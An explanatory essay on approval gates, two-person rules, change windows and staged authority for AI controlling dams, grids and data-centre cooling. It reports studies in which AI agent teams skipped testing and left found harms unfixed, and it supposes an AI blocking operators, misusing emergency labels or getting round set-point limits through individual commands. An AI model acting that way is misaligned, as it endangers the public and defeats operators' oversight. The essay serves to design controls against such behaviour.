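A two-person rule is a strict kind of approval gate. It delays an action until a second person has examined it and agreed to it, whereas a trading halt lasts for a time the exchange sets in advance. Both people must be authorised and able to judge whether the action is right, and it must be impossible for either to carry it out alone.

A second signature is weaker than a two-person rule because the signer may not understand the action, and the first person can often act first and collect the signature afterwards. A supervisor's approval is also weaker, because the supervisor may know less about a dam's gate than the operator does, and the operator acts alone once the supervisor agrees. The operator could open the gate to 70 per cent when the supervisor approved 60.

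The best-known two-person rules apply to nuclear weapons. *Two-Person Rule*, a US Army training text, requires at least two authorised people, each able to detect a wrong or unauthorised step in the task. A 2013 US Air Force instruction, since replaced, required units to identify "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people had to be present for any task. In missile silos, the equipment also enforces the rule because, according to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, a launch takes two keys set too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed.

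President and the Bomb records that the 2013 instruction let staff break the rule if an emergency immediately threatened people's safety or a weapon's security, but war-plan exercises did not count as emergencies. A missile also stays safely in its silo if the two people disagree, whereas a rising reservoir has no such safe holding state.

### A second person in the cockpit

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing everyone on board. Three days later, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a temporary recommendation that airlines reassess the risks of a pilot leaving the cockpit and, based on that assessment, keep at least two authorised people there at all times or take equivalent measures.

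The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argued in *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016) that such measures were not based on a thorough assessment of threats and risks, and that the accident was extremely rare. After asking the industry for feedback, EASA relaxed the recommendation in July 2016 to let each airline assess its own risks and decide whether to keep a second person in the cockpit. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Australia's regulator also relaxed its rule.

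EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (May 2026) reinstates the recommendation to keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, mainly because a pilot left alone behind a locked door may fall ill. It lists four serious events since 2012, the latest on a Lufthansa flight in 2024. It also cites experience in the US, China, Japan and at some European airlines, where two-person policies had not created risks greater than that of a pilot being locked out. This is reasonable evidence that the policy does little harm, but the events are too rare to show how many crashes it prevents. The recommendation is not binding, and national authorities may accept other measures that are equally safe.

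Under the cockpit policy, the remaining pilot can still fly the plane alone, so it is not a true two-person rule. The second person may be a flight attendant with over a year's experience, who sits away from the controls, operates the door and raises the alarm, but is not expected to judge the flying. A utility could use a similar second person at night, such as a security guard who cannot judge whether a gate opening is right but can stop the AI and phone an engineer.

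### The false missile alert in Hawaii

At 8:07 on the morning of 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency warned the whole state that a ballistic missile was on its way. A warning officer had sent the alert during a drill, and later reported having believed the attack was real. The drill's announcement did include the words "This is not a drill" (MPR News, 2018). *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, by the US communications regulator, the FCC, records that the state agency took 13 minutes to deny the alert on social media and 38 minutes to send a correction through the official alert systems.

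The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* reports that until Hawaii's false missile alert in January 2018, one officer could send an alert without confirmation from another. Hawaii's Emergency Management Agency then required two credentialed warning officers to validate every alert and test. It also required advance notice of drills to supervisors, wrote a template for correcting false alerts and stopped running missile drills.

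A second officer who knew about the drill would probably have stopped the alert. One who had heard only the same announcement might also have believed it, so telling officers about drills may matter as much as having a second officer.

The two-person rule would not have sped up the correction, which was slow partly because the agency had no procedure for recalling a false alert. Requiring two officers for a correction could make it even slower. One person should therefore normally be able to stop a dangerous action. At the dam, any operator should be able to halt a gate that the AI is moving, even if closing it again requires two.

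### How much a second checker adds

Suppose two people check an action and each misses 10 per cent of errors. If their mistakes are independent, the second person misses 10 per cent of the errors the first missed, so 1 per cent of all errors get past both. But if the second person misses half of what the first missed, 5 per cent get past both.

In general, the share of errors that gets through is *m* × *q*, where *m* is the share the first person misses and *q* is the share of those that the second person also misses. The second person's overall record is not enough to determine *q*, because the errors a colleague missed tend to be the hard ones. Someone who catches 90 per cent of all errors may still miss half of these.

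In a systematic review of double-checking in hospitals, Koyama and colleagues (2020) distinguish two sources of error. Some errors come from one person, such as a slip in arithmetic, and a second person is unlikely to make the same slip. Others come from outside, such as an illegible label, and could mislead both people. Checking independently reduces these errors, but only if the first person does not tell the second what to expect. A nurse who asks "This is 5 milligrams, isn't it?" has primed the colleague to see a 5. An operator who reads the AI's explanation before looking at the river gauges is primed in the same way.

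### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Hospitals have used double checks for decades, and researchers have compared error rates with and without them. Several results below are odds ratios, where a value under 1 means double-checked doses had fewer errors. If the range in brackets includes 1, the difference could be due to chance.

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Geriatric wards, 129,234 doses | 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks, 2.98 with single checks |
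| Adult wards in Finland, 1,058 doses | Odds ratio 0.44 (0.27–0.72) |
| US hospital, 5,238 insulin injections | Odds ratio 0.85 (0.59–1.21) after allowing for differences between nurses |
| Simulated patient, 43 pairs of nurses | 33% caught a wrong dose with double checks, 9% with single checks |
| Children's hospital, mandatory checks | Odds ratio 0.89 (0.65–1.21) |
| Children's hospital, voluntary checks | Odds ratio 0.71 (0.54–0.95) |

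Koyama and colleagues reviewed the studies behind the first four rows. They found 13 relevant studies, rated only three as good, and concluded there was little compelling evidence for double-checking. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

The geriatric trial suggests that real checks are far from independent. Errors fell by 29 per cent, so the second nurse caught only about 3 in 10 of the errors that would otherwise have reached patients, which makes *q* about 0.7. But the trial relied partly on voluntary reports, which miss many errors. The Finnish result is the most favourable, but nurses who double-check may also be more careful in other ways. In the simulation, the two groups handled different drugs, and the difference in how often they caught wrong doses could be due to chance.

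The results from the children's hospital come from *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020). Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses, of which 3,563 required a double check under hospital policy. Nurses did some kind of check on nearly all of the doses that required one, but only 36 checks, or 1 per cent, were independent. In 92.5 per cent of cases, one nurse had given the other information that could influence the check. These mandatory checks had no significant effect on errors. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it, errors were less common and potentially less serious. Perhaps they paid more attention because they had a reason to check, but careful nurses may also be more likely to volunteer.

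In other hospitals, staff often skip the check or do only part of it. Koyama and colleagues found that in studies of adult patients, nurses double-checked between 52 and 97 per cent of doses. In the earlier example, if the second of two independent checkers looked at only 52 per cent of actions, the share of errors getting through would rise from 1 per cent to 5.3 per cent. In the training exercise *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff performed a median of one of the seven steps in a double check. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, found that nurses skipped checks because they were interrupted, had heavy workloads, had no second nurse available or believed the risk was low.

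The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organisation, replied to Koyama and colleagues that hospitals should keep using independent double checks, but judiciously. Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving them for higher-risk situations and providing the staff to do them. That advice suits infrastructure too. A utility that required two people for every gate movement would probably get quick, primed approvals, but it might get real checks if it limited the rule to a few dangerous actions a month.

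### Diffusion of responsibility

People are often less likely to act when they know that others could. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. tianpan.co's *The AI Bystander Effect* (2026) describes an experiment by Latané and Darley in which participants heard someone having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent helped, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others could hear. If five people each had a 31 per cent chance of helping, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would help is 1 − 0.69^5, or 84 per cent, so the victim would be no safer than with a single listener.

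Adding a second checker can let more errors through. Suppose an operator working alone misses 10 per cent of errors, but relaxes when a colleague will also check, and then misses 25 per cent. If the colleague misses half of those, 12.5 per cent get through, more than if the operator had worked alone.

AI agents can behave in a similar way. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found across 12 tasks that teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but were less aligned. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why. In one task, a manager agent and eight coding agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost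 to $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

Across the five models tested, a single agent's software caught about 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than a team's. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the difference was 59 points. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, and less likely to fix a problem when they found one. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it, the 24-point difference fell to about 4 points. These behaviours explained less of the safety gap in another task, recommending news articles, where the gap was 3 to 17 points.

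Srinivasan and colleagues also tried approval gates, which required a reviewer to approve each piece of work before the coder could finish it. They tried dedicated reviewers, coders reviewing each other and the manager reviewing everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not work reliably either.

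Teams did better with one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. When the manager also wrote down the system's safety requirements before dividing up the work, the gain was about 32 points.

A utility should name the person responsible for an action's effects on the whole system, and give that person the authority to stop or change the action. That person must still check everything, because if one operator checked only the gate and another only the river, just one person would be looking for each kind of error.

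### Who should check an AI

If an AI counts as one of the two parties, it should need another party's agreement to act, but operators should be able to act without the AI's agreement. If an operator needed the AI's agreement to open a gate, the AI might block the right response to a flood, or fail when the operator needed it most.

An operator is the obvious second party because operators have different training from the AI and may know things that no sensor records, such as that a crew is working in the riverbed. But people tend to rely too much on an AI's output, and an operator who sees its recommendation first is primed to agree. One remedy is to show the operator the instrument readings and ask what gate opening they would choose before revealing the AI's choice. If the operator chooses 55 per cent and the AI recommends 70, they have a specific difference to resolve.

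Another company's model could check commands at any hour and answer in seconds. However, two models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes, and both may rely on the same faulty gauge, so coming from different companies is not good evidence that their checks are independent. Srinivasan and colleagues ran every team on a single Claude model, so their results do not show whether a mixed team would check better. A utility could estimate *q* by giving both models a set of known bad commands. If the first model approved 20 of these and the second approved 10 of the same 20, the estimate would be 50 per cent, but with so few cases the true figure could easily be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent.

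A deterministic simulation, like a relay, always produces the same output for the same input, and unlike a second person, it does not tire or defer to a senior colleague. Hospital barcode scanners similarly use fixed rules to check a drug against the patient's record. Koyama and colleagues reviewed a study of 12 rural hospitals in which 4 of 12 errors reached patients where nurses used barcodes, compared with 9 of 10 where they used double checks. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that a mechanical check can be better than a second person at catching the errors it is designed for. It can still miss other errors, since a scanner cannot detect that a doctor ordered the wrong drug and a river simulation cannot warn about a crew that nobody entered into it.

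For most unprecedented actions, the best combination of checks is probably a simulation and an operator, because they are likely to miss different things. A second model could add another check, but it should not replace the operator until tests show that *q* is low. If a mistake could flood a town, two people should review the action in addition to the simulation.

### A two-person rule in EU law

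Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The AI doesn't count as one of the two, so the law is stricter than a rule that pairs an AI with one operator.

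The requirement does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, which could exempt some of the most serious identifications. An explanatory passage in the EU AI Act allows the two people to come from different organisations and one of them to be the system's operator, and it warns against unnecessary burdens or delays. A further line, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, suggests that automatic logs of the two verifications could be enough. Such logs would record that two people clicked "confirm", but not whether the second had already seen the first one's answer, and the children's hospital also had very high compliance on paper.

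The rule will apply from 2 December 2027, and it does not cover AI that runs power, water or transport.

### Finding a second person at night

At the children's hospital, a double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours of work per 1,000 doses. Observers worked only between 7 am and 10 pm, when a second nurse is easier to find than overnight. A control room with one operator on duty may have to wake someone for the second check. If the on-call engineer needs twenty minutes to log in, as in the earlier dam example, the check cannot start until then.

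The earlier model of waiting allows a rough estimate of how much extra delay a second reviewer justifies. In that model, one reviewer catches 60 per cent of harmful actions. A second, independent reviewer who caught 60 per cent of the rest would raise the total to 84 per cent. That improvement justifies about four minutes of extra waiting if good actions stay useful for an average of 60 minutes, and about eight seconds if they stay useful for an average of two minutes. In both cases, the twenty-minute wait would do more harm than the second check prevented.

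The dam is an exception because its operators can calculate that they have two hours and twenty minutes. A grid operator with fifteen minutes to rebalance supply and demand would run out of time before the engineer logged in.

Keeping a second person on site avoids the wait but costs much more. Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time employees working 1,750 hours each. Hwaseong's water plant already has teams of four on shift, so a second check there would mostly take up the attention of existing staff, whereas a small utility might have to double its night staff.

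Requiring two people to approve an action also makes it more likely that approval will come too late. If each of two engineers is reachable 90 per cent of the time, both are reachable only 81 per cent of the time. If three engineers are on call and any two can approve, at least two are reachable 97 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the engineers' absences are independent, but one storm can block all their roads and overload the control room's phones. A utility should therefore test the arrangement with unannounced calls on stormy nights, and decide in advance what a single operator may do when no one else answers.

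## Change-management windows

A change-management window is a scheduled period in which staff may alter a running system, such as a control room's software or a phone network's settings. Before it opens, they assess the change, approve it and prepare a way to undo it, so the window acts as a deliberation delay on their own work. Scheduling risky work in advance also means operators don't have to find a second reviewer in the middle of the night.

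Operators restrict changes to set windows because changes cause many failures. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's estimate that changes cause roughly 70 per cent of the outages in its live systems.

### From request to rollback

Kapel and colleagues describe the process at ING, a Dutch bank with over 15,000 engineers. An engineer logs the proposed change. The team rates its risk by how likely it is to fail and how much damage a failure would do. They also note any other teams and changes it depends on. The product's owner must approve the change and accept the risk. Otherwise the bank cancels the change. The team makes the change within the agreed window and checks that it works. If it doesn't, they follow a rollback plan, which restores the earlier version or repairs the damage.

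Utilities, railways and telecoms companies follow much the same steps but choose windows to suit their work. A railway might install new signalling software over a weekend while the line is closed and test it before the first train on Monday. A phone company might work before dawn, when few people are calling. A mistake during quiet hours affects fewer customers, but fewer experts are awake to fix it.

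Operators also declare freezes, periods when they allow no changes except urgent ones. A grid operator might freeze its control software during a heat wave, when it has little spare capacity to absorb a mistake. The freeze delays useful repairs, so operators have to decide which faults they can tolerate until it ends.

The bank ING made about 175,000 changes in the year to October 2023, and about 2.4 per cent of them caused a serious incident. The true share may be higher, because Kapel and colleagues could count only incidents that staff had traced to a change. They trained three machine-learning models on the bank's records, and the best one identified risky changes better than the fixed rules the bank was using. The wording of the request and details of the team making the change were among the most influential inputs. The model's risk score is meant to show which changes need a closer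 look, and a person still approves each one.

### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Change managers commonly sort changes into three categories, which together answer the question of what has to wait.

| Category | Example at a water company | Does it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Replacing a failed screen by following a written procedure | No, because someone approved the procedure in advance |
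| Normal | Installing a new version of the pump-control software | Yes, until someone approves it and the window opens |
| Emergency | Closing a security hole that attackers are already using | Only for a shortened approval, with a fuller review afterwards |

A standard change is pre-authorised. A normal change must be approved and then wait for its change window. An emergency change is exempt from these requirements, though usually not from all review.

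People who list dangerous actions will leave some out. This system avoids that weakness because managers instead list the changes that don't have to wait, and everything else is a normal change unless it is urgent. Someone therefore still reviews a dangerous change that the managers didn't think of, although a harmless change they forgot to list waits unnecessarily. This default is sensible for software, where the old version usually keeps running, but much less safe for a reservoir that keeps filling during the wait.

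A normal change can become a standard one after staff have made it several times without trouble. This is a practical way to build precedents, but only successes with the same change under similar conditions count. Managers should also limit the total effect of repeated changes, so that small pre-approved steps cannot add up to the slow drift described earlier.

### The North American grid standard

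Change management is compulsory for the computers that run North America's main power grid. The rules are in a standard called CIP-010, from the grid standards body NERC. NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024), the final draft of a new version, also shows the text of the version it will replace. Under that older version, utilities keep a baseline for each important system, which lists its operating system, other software, open network ports and security patches. Any departure from the baseline triggers these duties:

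| When | What the utility must do |
|---|---|
| Before the change | Authorise and document it |
| Before the change | Work out which security controls it could affect |
| Before the change | Check that new software is genuine and unaltered, if the supplier provides a way to do so |
| Before the change, on high-impact systems | Test it on a separate system, or on the live one in a way that limits harm, where technically feasible |
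| After the change | Verify that the security controls still work, and record the results |
| Within 30 days after the change | Update the baseline |

If a utility uses a separate test system, it must record how that system differs from the live one and how it accounted for the differences. The rule is useful for AI too, because a simulation, such as a model of a river, always differs from the real thing.

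CIP-010 sets no minimum wait, so a utility that finishes the tests and gets authorisation in an hour can go ahead. The tests cover only cybersecurity, such as whether access controls and malware protection still work. A new AI model for planning a utility's switching could pass every test without anyone checking whether its plans were good.

In March 2026, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the new version and ten related standards in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). Utilities increasingly run several virtual computers on one physical machine and can create or move them quickly, which makes a fixed baseline hard to maintain. The new version drops the baseline and instead requires authorisation for changes that alter how security controls behave. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee compliance, gives 1 July 2028 as the effective date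 in its *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026), though utilities may adopt the new version sooner. Ontario's grid operator, IESO, lists the same date in *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026).

The new version also fits the three categories better. Utilities may authorise a system in advance to make changes automatically, much like a standard change. In a "CIP Exceptional Circumstance", such as a natural disaster or an imminent equipment failure, they may also skip the test before a change. NERC waives only the test, so someone has to authorise the change and verify that the security controls still work.

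### Whether outside approval prevents failures

The main evidence on approval delays comes from surveys by DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme at Google Cloud that studies how organisations build and run software. For DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), almost 1,000 people answered questions about the main application or service they worked on. DORA sorted them into four performance groups using four measures:

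- how often they released changes
- how long a finished change took to reach users
- how long they took to restore service after a failure
- what share of changes caused a failure

People whose organisations required an outside board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. That figure overstates the case against approval, because two of the four performance measures are about speed. A week-long approval slows a team down, which makes it more likely to fall in the lowest group even if the approval also prevents failures.

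DORA's separate test of failure rates is more relevant. It found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes, and more approvals were associated with slower releases, larger batches and higher failure rates. But as DORA notes, organisations often add approvals after a run of failures, so a survey taken at one time can't show whether the approvals led to the failures, the failures led to the approvals, or both.

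The results may not carry over to infrastructure either. About 38 per cent of respondents worked in technology, while energy and telecoms each accounted for 3 per cent, or about 30 people. Respondents reported their own failure rates, and the survey measured how often changes failed, not how much harm each failure did. An approval step that prevented one regional blackout in ten years would barely alter the failure rate but could easily be worth the delay.

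DORA's *Streamlining change approval* advises teams to have a colleague check each change during development and to use automated tests to catch mistakes early. It warns against putting every change through the same process, because reviewers then have less time for the dangerous ones. It also notes that people far removed from a change may not understand its effects. This suggests that someone who knows the river should review an AI's changes at a dam, even if a committee at head office has more authority.

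The September 2025 edition concentrated on AI-assisted programming. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) describes a larger study, with nearly 5,000 survey responses and over 100 hours of qualitative data. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports that AI helped teams deliver more software but often made it less stable. Harvey told TechTarget that the study measured effects in standard deviations, so the results are relative and don't show how many more changes failed. If the pattern holds at utilities, their reviewers will have more changes to check and more faults to find.

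### The Rogers outage of July 2022

On 8 July 2022, a mistaken change took down the whole network of Rogers, one of Canada's largest phone and internet companies. The telecoms regulator, the CRTC, commissioned a review from Xona Partners, published as *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024).

Rogers was upgrading its core network, which carried both mobile and home services, in seven phases over several weeks. It initially rated the work high-risk, but its risk algorithm lowered the rating because of earlier successes, first to medium and then, for the sixth phase, to low. Work rated low-risk did not need extra scrutiny, senior approval or a laboratory test.

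At 4:43 a.m., staff deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which pass data between customers and the core, to tidy up their configuration. The filter had limited how much internet routing information these routers sent to the core. Without it, the distribution routers sent far more than the core routers could process. Core equipment began failing within two minutes, and by 4:58 the excess information had stopped all the core routers from handling traffic.

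More than 12 million customers lost service, as did the Interac payment network. Many people could not call 9-1-1. Rogers's radio masts were still working, so most phones stayed connected to them instead of switching to another company's network for emergency calls. Some calls got through, either over Rogers's older 2G and 3G equipment or because a newer phone found another network by itself. Emergency alerts from public authorities could not reach Rogers's mobile customers either. Rogers took almost four hours to notify the companies that route 9-1-1 calls.

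The failure also cut engineers off from the routers, which they normally reached through a management network that ran over the same core. Rogers had to send staff to the sites. Many could not phone each other until the company delivered SIM cards from its competitors, and it began sending these to remote sites only after nearly five hours. Staff had also made several other changes in the same window, and they first looked for the fault in the core routers. They took about 14 hours to trace it to the distribution routers. They then restored service region by region, limiting how many phones could reconnect at once to avoid overloading the network again. The outage lasted about 26 hours.

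Rogers had treated the success of five phases as evidence about the sixth. That would be weak evidence even if all the phases had been alike, because a type of change that fails one time in ten still succeeds five times in a row 59 per cent of the time. The earlier phases also had not shown what would happen without the filter. Deleting the filter was therefore an unprecedented action for the purposes of a deliberation delay, even though it was part of a familiar project.

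A longer wait alone would probably not have prevented the outage, since Rogers had weeks to examine the plan. Its audits of each change's settings also did not flag the deletion. Xona Partners concluded that Rogers should have treated a change of this kind as high-risk and tested it in a laboratory. Like a protection system on a power line, a limit on how much routing information the core routers would accept could have stopped the failure even if every reviewer had missed the mistake.

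Rogers later added those limits, built a separate management network and replaced its risk algorithm. Xona Partners found that the new algorithm would have rated the change that caused the outage as high-risk, but cautioned that it was complex and that its effectiveness would become clear only with use. The CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) told Rogers that its measures had addressed the cause of the outage.

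### Batching and relabelling

Windows have two side effects that a rule for AI could share. The first is that changes pile up while they wait, so staff make many at once. Suppose a utility makes 20 changes in one night and each has a 2.4 per cent chance of causing an incident, as at ING. If the chances are independent, the night has a 38 per cent chance of at least one incident. Making one change a night for 20 nights would cause just as many incidents on average, but staff would know which change to undo. When all 20 are made together, any of them could be the cause, and so could any of the 190 pairs of changes that might interfere with each other.

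Pending changes accumulate during a freeze, so the week after it ends can be dangerous. Xona Partners recommends limiting the number of changes in a window and using tools that roll changes back automatically. Held AI actions could accumulate in the same way, and a reviewer who returned from a break and approved six gate movements at once might release too much water.

The other side effect is that engineers relabel normal changes as emergencies. If a normal change takes a week and an emergency change takes an hour, an engineer with an overdue repair has a good reason to do this, and the repair then gets less testing. DORA recommends making the normal process fast and reliable enough to use in emergencies too, which removes most of the incentive.

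Reporting also helps. The new grid standards let a utility substitute its own safeguard if it can show that a system cannot perform a required action. FERC objected that utilities would be granting themselves exceptions without telling anyone, so it ordered NERC to write clear criteria, make utilities report each use and send FERC anonymised totals every year. A regulator could treat an AI's emergency actions the same way. If their share rose from 2 to 20 per cent in a year without unusual weather, then probably either the normal route is too slow or the AI or its operators are misusing the emergency label.

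Changes can also end up in a lighter category unintentionally, as happened with the ratings at Rogers. A utility should therefore check a sample of its low-risk changes as well as its emergency changes.

### Updating an AI and letting it act

Change management applies much more to changes in a controller than to the controller's actions. A water company needs approval to install a new pump controller, but nobody files a request each time the controller starts a pump. ING's 175,000 changes a year come to about 480 a day. If each action needed its own request, an AI that took 2,000 actions a day, as in the earlier example, would need more than four times as many requests as the bank.

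Windows work much better for updates to the AI model, because a plant can usually keep using the old version for another week. Before a water company installs a new model, engineers could run it on records of last year's storms and compare its choices with the operators'. The records cannot show how the river would have responded to different choices, so the engineers would also need a simulator. They could then run the new model in advisory mode beside the old one and switch over on a dry weekday morning, perhaps starting with a small part of the system, with the old version ready to restore.

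The same process suits new set-points (the target values a controller maintains), wider operating limits, and permission to use new equipment. Each is a single decision that affects thousands of later actions, so an hour spent reviewing it is worth much more than an hour spent reviewing one valve movement. But reviewing set-point changes is not enough if the AI can get the same result through individual commands. An AI that is not allowed to raise a reservoir's target level could still raise the water by keeping the gate nearly shut, so the plant also needs a fixed limit on the actual water level.

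The list of controlled changes has to be longer for agents built on language models, because a new note in an agent's memory could change its decisions as much as a software update could. An agent that can write its own notes can alter its behaviour without anyone filing a request. Operators could require approval for lasting changes to the agent's instructions and tools, and clear or inspect its memory at set times.

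Freezing updates doesn't guarantee steady performance. CISA and its partner agencies warn that a model can become less accurate when its inputs are unlike its training data, or when the plant's processes change. A model that a utility froze before storm season might therefore get worse during the season.

Windows are a poor fit for single control actions in an emergency. If the AI at the dam decides to open the spillway gate to 70 per cent, it cannot wait for next Tuesday's window. But the operators could have reviewed that opening months earlier and made it a standard change for stated conditions, such as a minimum water level, a minimum inflow and no one working downstream. The AI could then open the gate at once when all the conditions held. If a crew had signed in to work in the riverbed, it would have to ask first.

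## Staged commitment

Operators can pre-authorise only the actions they have thought of. When an AI chooses an action that nobody has reviewed, staged commitment lets it carry out a small part immediately, check the result, and then continue or undo that part.

People also use "staged" for the way a utility introduces an AI, which may first monitor the plant, then advise, then control part of it and finally all of it. Staging the introduction tests whether the AI's choices are generally good enough to give it more authority, whereas staging an action tests a single choice. A utility needs both, because an AI that has run a dam well for two years can still be wrong about a gate opening that nobody has tried.

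### Giving an AI authority in stages

| Stage | What the AI does | What operators can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Chooses actions, which software only records | How its choices differ from those of the existing controller |
| Advisory mode | Recommends actions to a person | How the plant responds to the recommendations people accept |
| Limited closed loop | Controls part of the plant, or all of it within narrow limits | How the plant responds when the AI acts alone |
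| Full closed loop | Controls the whole plant within its normal limits | How the AI copes with rare conditions, as they occur |

*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for AI that controls liquid cooling in data centres, proposes a similar sequence. Engineers would develop the AI in a simulator, test it on physical equipment, and then run it in shadow mode at a live site. The AI would next get supervised control of a non-critical part of the cooling. Shadow mode is safe because the AI doesn't control any equipment, but like a test on past records, it can't show how the plant would have responded to the AI's choices.

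The best-known case of staged authority is the cooling of Google's data centres. In 2016, Google and its AI lab DeepMind built a system that recommended settings, which operators vetted and applied. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reported that the AI was by then controlling the cooling directly at several sites. Operators had asked about automating the process because applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Operators can therefore push to give an AI direct control because advisory mode is tiring, whether or not its record justifies giving it more authority.

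Every five minutes, the AI took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how possible actions would affect energy use. It discarded actions it had low confidence in, then chose the one that would use the least energy within limits the operators had set. The data centre's own control system checked the instruction against a second set of limits before carrying it out. Operators could switch back to the old rules at any time, and the system automatically dropped to a neutral state if the AI broke a limit.

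Google kept the AI within a narrower range than the plant allowed, accepting smaller savings. The improvement in cooling efficiency still grew from 12 per cent to about 30 per cent in nine months, an increase that Gamble and Gao attribute to more data. Google planned to widen the limits as the technology matured.

The most detailed recent successor is a trial at a commercial data centre in China, which Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The operator first let the AI control only 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room, then 6 once the method had proved effective, and then all of them. Over 2,000 hours in 2024, the AI made cooling 14 to 21 per cent more efficient and never broke a safety limit. Zhan and colleagues also built a test site with 22 servers, where they ran a comparison that nobody could have run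 in a live data centre and found that some rival methods used less energy but let the air get too warm.

Two thousand hours without a violation is good evidence about ordinary operation but weak evidence about rare failures. If violations occurred at random, a true rate of one every 670 hours, or about 13 a year, would produce a clean record of that length 5 per cent of the time. The trial also provides little evidence about the once-in-ten-years conditions that a deliberation delay is mainly meant for.

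Other companies have followed a similar route. According to Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), the company trained an AI in a simulator, then tried it at one data centre, where it cut the energy used by supply fans by 20 per cent on average and water use by 4 per cent. Meta has since extended the approach to its air-cooled data centres. FLUIX AI (2026), a start-up, announced that its software had taken direct control of cooling at a small data centre in Tennessee, within limits the operators set. The savings it reports are estimates from a model, and according to its press release, most AI in data centres still only monitors and advises.

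The evidence is weaker than the number of announcements suggests. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site would achieve. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real deployments.

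Operators should also be able to reduce an AI's authority. In *When AI Meets the Power Grid*, Antukh (2026) describes a maintenance model that passes every review before a power company installs it. Six months later, the pattern of sensor data shifts and the model starts to miss alerts, so a turbine runs past its service limit. A utility could return an AI to advisory mode whenever its predictions drift or someone replaces important sensors, provided staff can still run the plant themselves.

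### When operators can divide an action

Staging a single action works only if operators can divide it, the first step reveals something about the rest, and the system is safe between steps.

Operators can usually carry out an action in stages if it changes a quantity. A power station raising its output from 200 to 400 megawatts can stop at 250 while the control room checks voltages and the load on nearby lines. But a circuit breaker is either open or closed, so operators can't close it in stages. Sometimes they can divide the larger job instead, for example by reconnecting one street before the rest of a town.

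An action that operators could split into stages may still happen all at once. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from Europe's association of grid operators on the Iberian blackout of April 2025, found that some generators had no limit on how fast they changed their output. Their output sometimes changed as abruptly as if equipment had been switched on or off, and fast changes in output at some plants caused fast changes in voltage. A limit on the rate of change would make an AI's commands take effect gradually even if the AI did not stage them.

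### What the first step reveals

Operators can learn a lot from early steps, as they do when starting up a new nuclear reactor. The owner raises the power in stages and stops at hold points, which are power levels the reactor may not exceed until someone has accepted the results so far.

At Flamanville 3 in France, the operating licence required the owner, EDF, to get approval from the nuclear regulator, ASNR, before going above 25 per cent of full power. ASNR's bulletin *Flamanville EPR* (2025) reports that EDF's tests had to show that the system that monitors and protects the core was available, and that the core was behaving as designed. ASNR also inspected the reactor and analysed the significant events that EDF had reported. EDF needed another approval to go above 80 per cent.

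The approval added little delay at the first hold point. Nuclear Engineering International's *Flamanville 3 full power delayed until autumn* (2025) reports that EDF applied on 21 January 2025 and the regulator agreed on 31 January, but that the reactor went offline in February for checks and maintenance and stayed off the grid until 19 April. According to EDF's *Update on the Flamanville EPR* (2025), approval to pass 80 per cent came on 12 December and the reactor reached full power on 14 December. This was more than 15 months after the first nuclear chain reaction.

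Hold points suit reactors partly because a reactor can stay at 25 per cent power for weeks, and the main cost is the electricity it doesn't sell. But they couldn't show EDF how equipment would behave at full power, so the last step was also an experiment. Slow damage may not show up during the ramp at all. *Flamanville EPR hits full power*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that about five of more than 60,000 fuel rods were found damaged in Taishan 1, a reactor of the same design in China. As a precaution, EDF plans to fit reinforced fuel at Flamanville after the reactor's first shutdown.

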